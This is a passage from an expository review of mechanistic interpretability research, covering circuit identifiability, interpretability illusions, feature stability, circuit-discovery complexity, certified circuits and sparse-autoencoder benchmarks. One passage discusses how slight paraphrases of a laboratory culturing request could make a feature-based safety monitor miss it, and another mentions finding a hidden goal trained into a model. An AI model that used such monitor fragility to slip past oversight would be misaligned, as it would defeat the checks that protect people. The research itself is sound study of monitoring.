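Different networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task, so it is risky to apply an explanation of one network to another. This is not a failure of identifiability, because each network could still have only one valid explanation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that add two numbers modulo 59. The networks represent the numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

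An earlier study by Nanda and colleagues had found that such a network adds the angles of the two points, as one would to work out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. They found that other networks seemed to take the midpoint between the two points instead, and called this the pizza algorithm because the midpoint lies inside the circle. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give each candidate answer c these scores:

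clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula measures how far the midpoint between the two numbers is from the centre of the circle. On a clock face, 11 + 1, 10 + 2 and 9 + 3 all equal 12, so the clock algorithm gives the right answer the same score each time. In the pizza algorithm, the factor is 0.87 for 11 and 1, 0.5 for 10 and 2, and 0 for 9 and 3. Because 9 and 3 are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which contains no information about the sum.

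The algorithms therefore differ in how they score pairs with the same sum. Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight the two inputs equally. They measured how much the right answer's score depended on the difference between the inputs, on a scale where 0 means it depended only on the difference and higher values mean it depended on the difference less. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17, as expected from the pizza algorithm, and the ordinary one scored 0.85.

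Another test compared how the output responded to a small change in each input. The responses should be the same in the pizza algorithm, which averages the inputs, but generally not in the clock algorithm, which multiplies them. Their similarity was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

When the researchers restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores and the clock formula about 75%. The full network handles pairs like 9 and 3 by using several circles that order the numbers differently, so numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

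Two later papers with several authors in common dispute the contrast between the algorithms. One of them, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), describes the clock and the pizza as two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. In this account, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer fits all the groups well. This resembles working out a number below 91 from its remainders. If dividing by 7 leaves 3 and dividing by 13 leaves 10, the number must be 10. If this account is right, the clock and the pizza are compatible at this level, but they could still differ in how each group calculates its candidates.

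In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They studied the inputs to whole groups of neurons, including groups from the models Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the clock and the pizza network, these inputs formed a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Across hundreds of networks, the places where neurons were most active were also distributed very similarly under the two kinds of attention.

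This is good evidence that the first layer of neurons receives much the same information in both kinds of network, but weaker evidence that the networks run the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the test of whether the output responds to both inputs alike, and measured the gap between the two kinds of network with a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions. The gap was 0.78 on this test, but only 0.03 for the places where neurons were most active.

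They also report that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum, as they would under the clock algorithm. These networks may therefore use mostly the pizza algorithm and some of the clock. Neither a comparison of discs nor a single number for the whole network would show how much each algorithm contributes to the answer.

### Does there have to be one right explanation?

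One reply to these results is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. This is a good reply when choosing a different explanation wouldn't change what anyone does. A person using the XOR network, for example, would lose nothing by choosing "not (both or neither)" over "at least one, and not both". But sometimes the choice does affect what people do. An explanation that leaves out a backup may predict every normal answer correctly, but it would mislead someone who wanted to remove the ability.

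Stricter criteria can reduce the number of explanations. The most familiar criterion is simplicity, but Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor size singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that researchers should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more part. Networks also don't necessarily use the shortest algorithm. Some apparently use the pizza algorithm, even though it needs several circles to correct its errors.

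A more promising criterion is that an explanation must account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Many of the 85 XOR circuits may have passed only because the researchers deleted everything else, which tests whether a circuit can do the task alone. If two circuits can each do it alone, a complete account has to include both and say how their outputs combine, so they are no longer rival explanations. The accuracy proofs apply a similar standard, because they count every difference between the explanation and the network against the explanation. But they worked for only about half of the networks, and those had a single hidden layer and 14,400 possible inputs. Criteria also have to be stated before anyone can use them to compare explanations, which is one reason to ask researchers to disclose their assumptions.

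The problem may mostly affect toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that real models may be different, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. Their own results suggest two opposing effects. Language models are far larger than the XOR networks, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also do far more tasks with the same parts, which should reduce it. Nobody can count the circuits in a language model to see which effect is stronger.

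Physicists have long used both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a moving object in different terms but predict the same result for every experiment. Philosophers use the term "underdetermination" when there isn't enough evidence to choose between theories, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that some explanations of neural networks may be underdetermined too.

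The comparison fits explanations that differ only in wording, but most of the rivals here make different predictions about some intervention, such as forcing P and Q off together or comparing 11 + 1 with 9 + 3. In these cases the evidence so far is insufficient, but more would help. The harder limit may be the amount of computation that a full search requires. Researchers might be unable to find the best explanation, or to rule out a rival nobody has thought of, even if an experiment could tell the two apart.

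## Extending a claim to new inputs and larger models

Wang and colleagues tested their indirect-object circuit on sentences built from 15 templates. The claim that the circuit accounts for the model's answers on those sentences is local, meaning that it covers a known set of inputs. A global claim would be that the model finds indirect objects this way on every possible input. Researchers usually test local claims, but predicting what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation requires something closer to a global one.

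A result on a test set may not hold for all possible inputs, even in a simple system. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studied a digit classifier that reads sixteen image blocks, each with one of four values, and asked how many blocks it needs to keep making the same predictions. Eleven blocks were enough for the 510 distinct inputs in the test set, but the classifier needed fifteen for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. Simas removed inputs rather than internal parts, but a neuron can also look unnecessary because the test set lacks the inputs where it matters.

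### Early illusions

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to find what neurons in BERT's last layer represent by collecting the ten sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to represent song titles. But its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940, and those from novels described people taking things out of a coat or a briefcase.

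Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators who didn't know which sets of sentences were random found a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons and in 14% of the random sets. Across four collections of text, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets that came from random directions in activation space, about the same rate as for neurons.

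Bolukbasi and colleagues say this happens mainly because BERT places similar sentences close together and puts each collection of text in its own region of the space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar, whatever the direction represents. In the same way, the northernmost towns in Italy are mostly German-speaking, but those in France are not, so being further north doesn't generally make a town German-speaking.

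These results show that a clear pattern in one collection is weak evidence for a claim about all inputs. The neurons may still have a consistent meaning, since the annotators saw only the ten strongest examples from each collection and could have missed something more abstract. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

Simplifying a network can mislead in a similar way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, and its second attention layer did this using nesting depth. The researchers simplified that layer by keeping only the directions along which its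 activations varied most in 1,000 training strings, a common way to make activations easier to read.

With only four directions left, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on new strings whose nesting patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the network had learned. One likely reason is that activations can vary little along a direction in the training strings, even when that direction encodes a distinction the network needs for other strings.

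Another simplification made the model look better than it was. Friedman and colleagues forced the layer to attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, which changed accuracy little except on strings with deeper nesting than in training. On those strings, the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better. They found similar gaps between the original and simplified versions of larger models trained to complete Java code, when they tested both versions on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger where the model had to use one feature precisely, and smaller where several nearby clues suggested the same answer.

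### How stable are the features under paraphrase?

An explanation should usually still hold when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this for replacement networks from five model families. They recorded the 20 most active features at one word of a sentence, then measured how many could drop out when earlier words changed. Their score is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. If 14 of the 20 features remain and six are replaced, the overlap is 14/26, or 0.54.

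They used three kinds of paraphrase: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word before the chosen one, and having a language model rephrase the sentence. These are the average overlaps across layers:

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
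| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Ladner and Althoff got these numbers by recording the activations for a set of paraphrases, drawing a box around them, and searching the box for the point with the least overlap. The numbers therefore do not compare pairs of real sentences. If two paraphrases give the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which may not correspond to any sentence. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, nearly all of the box consists of such combinations.

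Their main example has the same limitation. For a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 concerned biology. The permitted changes were as slight as replacing "someone" with "somebody", and a search of the resulting box found a point where all four biology features dropped out of the top eight. This suggests that a safety monitor based on those features could be fragile, but it doesn't show that changing "someone" to "somebody" would make the monitor miss the request.

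GPT-2 itself also changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. A good explanation might have to change in those cases too, so low overlap can't be attributed entirely to the replacement network. Comparing only paraphrases that didn't change the prediction would be more informative, although the model could still reach the same prediction in a different way.

High overlap would not be enough either, because a replacement network that always activated the same features would be perfectly stable and useless. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how far a replacement can depart from the part of the model it stands in for. If f is that part, r is its replacement and B is the box, the faithfulness gap is

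δ = the largest value of |fⱼ(h) − rⱼ(h)| over all points h in B and all output coordinates j

For a sparse autoencoder, f(h) is h, since the autoencoder tries to reproduce its input. Searching for bad points gives a lower limit on δ, because it finds an actual error of that size. A verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's outputs for a whole region of inputs, gives the upper limit. Both limits rose in GPT-2's later layers, so the growing error there was not just the result of the verifier overestimating it.

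Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty for errors anywhere in the box. This reduced the certified upper limit on the gap by about 90%, but the limit was still about 50 for a typical sentence, even though its paraphrases moved no coordinate more than about 0.7 from the middle of the box. The true gap may be smaller, because verifiers tend to overestimate. Only two or three of the original 20 features were certain to stay among the most active. The experiments are useful evidence about the stability of explanations, but they don't test whether the features identified for the original sentence were wrong.

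### Why stronger claims cost more

Testing more inputs makes a claim safer, but nobody can test them all in a large model. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation it takes to find circuits that meet various standards. One of their main examples is the sufficient-circuit problem. Given a network M and a limit u, the task is to find a circuit C of at most u neurons that gives the same output as M when all other neurons are deleted:

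- **Local version:** C(x) = M(x) for a given input x.
- **Global version:** C(x) = M(x) for every possible input x.

You can easily check a proposed solution to the local version by running the circuit on x. Finding one can be much harder, since a network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of neurons, or about 10³⁰. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, where "quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the local version is NP-complete, so a quick method for solving it would also give a quick method for every other problem in NP.

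In the global version, even checking a proposed circuit can be hard. A network with 50 yes-or-no inputs has about 10¹⁵ possible input combinations, and the circuit fails if it is wrong on any of them. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this version is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and which most computer scientists believe is larger. The problem has the form "is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, its output matches the network's?"

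P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, and whether P equals NP is an open question. If the two are different, no quick method can solve every case of either version. Adolfi and colleagues found that settling for a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest did not get around this, because the hard versions remained hard under every kind of approximation they considered. Limiting the depth of the network did not help either.

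Parameterized complexity studies whether a problem can be solved by an algorithm whose running time grows steeply only with some quantity that stays small in practice. If that quantity were depth, the sufficient-circuit problem would be manageable for shallow networks, however wide. Adolfi and colleagues showed that the problem is W[1]-hard for depth and several other quantities, which rules out such an algorithm if, as conjectured, the classes FPT and W[1] are different.

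People often believed that conjecture because it follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The parameterized results rely on the conjecture, so there is now one less reason to believe them, but the refutation does not disprove the conjecture itself. The proofs of NP-completeness never depended on the hypothesis.

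The refutation also did not make these problems easy, because a method can take less than exponential time and still be too slow to use. For example, 2^√n grows more slowly than an exponential, but for n = 10,000 it is 2¹⁰⁰, the number of sets of neurons in the small network above.

### How far the hardness results reach

These are worst-case results, so they show that some networks are hard to analyse, but the networks people train may be easier. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, but software solves many large practical cases of it and its relatives. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the local problem into this form and use the same software. They doubt that trained networks are much easier than the worst case, since circuit searches have often given poor or inconsistent results. But those results could have other causes, such as the choice of ablation.

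The proofs also concern multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units. Transformers contain such perceptrons, so the results are relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in language models. They are less relevant to a search among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Some of the proofs use networks with binary inputs and outputs, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether problems become easier if a circuit only has to approximate the network's output.

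Researchers rarely need the smallest possible circuit, and weaker requirements can be much cheaper to meet. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron that is known to break it if removed. For a single input, a method like this finds one quickly:

1. Put the neurons in any order. With none removed the network gives the right output, and with all of them removed it doesn't.
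2. Remove the first half of the list and test what remains.
3. If it still works, remove half of the rest of the list too. If it fails, put back half of what was just removed.
4. Continue until removing exactly one more neuron makes the circuit fail.

For 1,000 neurons this takes about ten tests. The method is fast because it ignores whether the other remaining neurons are needed. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, put quasi-minimality at the bottom of a scale with four grades, which they illustrate with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts:

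- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The output is 1 if an odd number of parts are 1. The repeated parts cancel out, so the output always equals x₂.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one part breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂ and v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
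| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

A search that starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time would remove v₆ and then stop, because removing any one of the remaining five parts changes the output. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ has no unnecessary parts, but it makes the network seem to compute x₂ in a roundabout way.

ACDC, which did well on the InterpBench models, also removes components one at a time when doing so hardly changes the output. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits and is unlikely to solve the harder problems. This would explain why its circuits can be useful yet contain unnecessary parts. It also suggests that researchers should not call such a circuit minimal or global without further evidence. But the complexity results don't explain why a particular account failed on new inputs. In the bracket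 models, the direct cause was how the researchers had simplified the network.

### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers can certify that a circuit's outputs stay close to the full network's across a whole region of inputs, such as all the images obtainable by changing each pixel of a photograph slightly. This covers more than testing a few inputs, but less than all possible inputs. Hadad and colleagues give the circuit and the full network the same input, and a verifier calculates whether their outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in the region. The search for a smaller circuit removes a part only if the verifier can certify that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance.

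They compared this with an ordinary search that tests only sampled inputs, using small image networks for four tasks. The third column gives the share of ordinary circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region:

| Task | Average parts, ordinary / certified | Ordinary circuits that held | Average time, ordinary / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s / 2,971 s |
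| MNIST, handwritten digits | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s / 612 s |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s / 991 s |
| TaxiNet, aircraft taxiing | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 180 s |

All the certified circuits held, as the method guarantees, and they needed only a few extra parts. Many of the ordinary circuits had therefore left out something that mattered for images almost identical to the ones tested.

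Hadad and colleagues used the same method to cover the choice of ablation, certifying circuits when the rest of the network is replaced with any value in a continuous range, rather than only with zeros or averages. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by ordinary searches with zeros or averages passed this test, depending on the task. If a circuit must pass both kinds of test and some technical conditions hold, adding parts to a working circuit can never break it. The one-at-a-time search then always reaches a subset-minimal circuit, instead of getting stuck as it does in the example with six parts.

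These guarantees are still local. A new photograph of a traffic sign usually differs from the old ones by more than a slight change to each pixel, so it falls outside the certified region. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and the certified searches took thousands of times longer than the ordinary ones.

### Proofs that cover every input

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of how networks work to prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs. The networks were one-layer transformers without MLPs that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could test every one and compare the proven minimum with the true accuracy.

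The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in a sequence that contains 10 and 12, the 12 gets almost 12 times as much attention as the 10.

Gross and colleagues used this structure to avoid testing every sequence. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so in (5, 9, 40, 12) the effect of 5 and 9 together lies between the effects of each alone. If the network is right on every related sequence that contains 40, 12 and at most one of 5 and 9, such as (5, 5, 40, 12) and (9, 9, 40, 12), it must also be right on the original. A shorter kind of proof uses more of the explanation, including the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

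| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Test sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Use the rest of the explanation too | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

These are averages over 151 trained networks. The second proof takes about four million times fewer calculations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation simplifies the network in ways that are not exactly true. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave stronger guarantees for networks that fitted the simplification more closely, so the strength of the guarantee can help measure how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity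 of any causal-mechanistic explanation, and Wu and colleagues used them to compare accounts of the group networks.

The main obstacle is the small errors that an explanation leaves out. Suppose that ten parts of a network each differ from the explanation by up to 0.1. The errors might mostly cancel and total about 0.3, but unless researchers can prove this, their proof has to allow for a total of 1.0. Errors can grow much faster when one part multiplies another's output. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices behind the attention scores one by one, the error they had to allow for became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, and suggest that guarantees for the typical case may be more practical than guarantees for the worst case.

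Such a proof also needs a precise definition of a correct output. This is simple for finding the largest of four numbers, but much harder for most of what people ask language models to do. The method is therefore more likely to help first with narrow properties that researchers can define exactly.

### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can train a network to be easier to analyse than an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers with most of their weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

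Gao and colleagues tested the models, which had learned to predict Python code, on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance with the rest of the network held at its average activations. These circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit from the full network severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

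One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
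3. That signal makes the model choose the matching mark.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This explanation predicts errors that the original test examples did not contain. With two open brackets among ten tokens, the average is 0.2. If the same nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, below the 0.1 for a flat list of ten tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones.

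Gao and colleagues found that the full model, not just the isolated circuit, did make this mistake on long lists. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. These results are better evidence for extending an explanation than another high score on similar examples, because a model that counted nesting levels would not make these mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists.

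Even these circuits explain only how the network does particular tasks. Only some of their parts kept the same meaning throughout the training data. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace the circuit without examples of the task. They also hand-picked the three circuits they studied because the circuits looked simple.

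*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation based on one task may not describe everything the weight does.

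Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect to train a frontier model this way. They suggest building sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3 and looking for patterns that recur in larger dense models. This would work only if sparse and dense models solve problems similarly. The shared error on long lists is encouraging but limited evidence that they do.

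A more direct approach is to train a sparse model together with an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues added "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer. They trained the sparse model so that the dense model's predictions stayed nearly the same when translated activations replaced its own. They then changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

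Both dense-model experiments used the same four-layer network and signals the researchers picked by hand. The bridged sparse model is also a replacement network, so it may match the dense one only on familiar inputs, which is the problem Ladner and Althoff studied. For larger models, Gao and colleagues propose training bridged sparse models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as text involving deception or refusal. This would take less compute, but would explain only part of what the model does.

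## Judging a theory by what it lets people do

Faithfulness scores and guarantees measure how well an explanation matches a network. Some critics care more about what people can do with the explanation. In 2022, Räuker and colleagues called interpretability research "largely unproductive" and wanted methods that help engineers diagnose and debug models. Lee and colleagues describe three such uses: repairing a known fault, detecting a bad mechanism behind answers that look right, and predicting failures before they happen.

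An explanation also has to compete with simpler methods. Suppose a model screens job applications unfairly. One team spends months finding the circuit responsible and ablates it, while another corrects the training data and retrains the model. If the second team gets a fairer model, the first team may still have identified the circuit correctly, but finding it was a poor way to solve the problem.

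### Finding a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the long-held assumption that knowing where a model stores a fact tells researchers where to change it. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and studied ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that overwrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. Meng's team had chosen the layer with causal tracing, their noise-based version of activation patching.

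Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and replaced each with a falsehood, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If p is the probability of the false answer, the success of an edit is

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises p from 0.01 to 0.90 scores 0.89 / 0.99, or about 90%. Edits at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, scored 99% on average, but they worked no better for facts that tracing had located in that layer. The correlation between tracing results and edit scores was slightly negative there, at −0.13, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

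These percentages are less striking than they look, because ROME averaged above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The other experiments are more convincing. The team also edited GPT-J by ordinary fine-tuning (further training), and tried erasing or strengthening facts as well as replacing them. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much still to explain, yet tracing never explained more than a further 3.2%.

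Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute, because information builds up gradually in the residual stream. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. It measures where a normal run carries the information, while an editor needs to know where a change would be most effective. Tracing did help with choosing which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

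### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Researchers have made this kind of comparison most often with sparse autoencoders. If their dictionary entries match the model's own concepts, a probe that reads a few entries should need fewer examples than one that reads raw activations, and accidental patterns should mislead it less. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected such probes to work better on unfamiliar data, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's account of its change of direction, reports that this was mostly false. For example, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

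In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained a probe on the dictionary entries, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

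They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on validation data, keeps the best and then uses it on new data. With plenty of balanced data, adding sparse autoencoders to the options would have made the average result slightly worse. The practitioner would have chosen them for 14 of the 113 tasks. An extra option can do harm because a method sometimes does best on validation data by luck.

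The harder conditions, where the team had expected an advantage, gave much the same result:

- With as few as two training examples, or with one answer much rarer than the other, adding sparse autoencoders produced no meaningful improvement.
- When the researchers gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label, a plain probe on raw activations did better on average.
- The plain probe also did better on most of the eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training ones, for instance by being in another language.

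One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The probe used eight entries, including one for living rooms and one for scientific equipment. Keeping only the living-room entry improved the score on the altered sentences, so the choice of entries caused part of the problem. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, also co-wrote this study, so the two negative results are not fully independent.

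Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering, which means changing activations so that a model writes about a chosen concept. They used 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models. One baseline, difference in means, takes a single subtraction:

v = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts without it

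Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations. A language model then gives the response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1, but 0 if any rating is 0. A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

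| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
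| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The third row from the bottom shows that much of the failure at detection came from bad labels. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose an entry, sparse autoencoders detected concepts nearly as well as the best methods. However, counting words, without looking inside the model, did about as well. Choosing entries this way did not improve steering.

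*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) partly reverses the steering result. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled dictionary entries with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They labelled an entry "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag and on few words elsewhere. They discarded rare tags and entries that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these entries came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but still fell short of prompting.

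The improvement suggests that the dictionaries already contained useful steering directions but that poor labels made them hard to find. However, the comparison favours sparse autoencoders, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the entries most likely to succeed, whereas AxBench tested each method on every concept on its list. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may not find a good entry for it. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure also requires labelled data, which can be used to compute a difference in means without training an autoencoder.

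Sparse autoencoders have outperformed other methods in some comparisons. Both Kantamneni and colleagues and the AxBench team cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. When labelled data was scarce, ablating entries in the autoencoder's dictionary worked better than the baselines.

### What success and failure are evidence for

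A false theory can be useful and a true one useless, so none of these results directly shows whether an explanation is true. ROME illustrates both possibilities. Its high success rate is only weak evidence that layer 6 stores the fact. If we treat the rewrite scores as success rates, an edit succeeds about 99% of the time in that layer and at least 96% of the time in nearly every other layer tested, so success multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at most 99/96, or about 1.03. And if tracing was right about where each fact was stored, knowing the location barely helped in choosing where to edit.

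Lee and colleagues give an example of how a wrong label can still be useful. In it, a model learns to translate into Spanish from texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and one neuron makes the translation masculine. A researcher could label this neuron "doctor" or "male", and both labels would predict its activity perfectly on such texts. Ablating the neuron would make the output less masculine whichever label is right, so a successful repair couldn't show which one is. To find out, the researcher would need to test the neuron on a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse. This matters because only the "doctor" label implies that the model infers gender from profession.

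The linear probe in AxBench had a detection score of 0.940, which is good evidence that the activations contain the concept, but its direction was almost useless for steering. Work on dormant pathways showed that a direction can steer well without being the one the model normally uses. Successful use therefore supports a claim about a mechanism only if it is a severe test, as when the sparse list-closing circuit led researchers to predict errors on long lists.

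When sparse autoencoders lose to a baseline on a task, the result is strong evidence against the claim that they are the best tool for it. It is also some evidence against the belief that their entries are the model's own concepts, since that belief was the reason for expecting them to do better. It is only weak evidence about whether a particular entry responds to living rooms.

The baselines in these comparisons also started with a concept to look for and examples of it. Sparse autoencoders need neither, so the DeepMind team still considers them powerful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team's examples include a model's internal signals for whether it knows a person or place, and a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Testing that claim would require comparing sparse autoencoders with other ways of finding unexpected things, such as reading a large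 sample of the model's answers.

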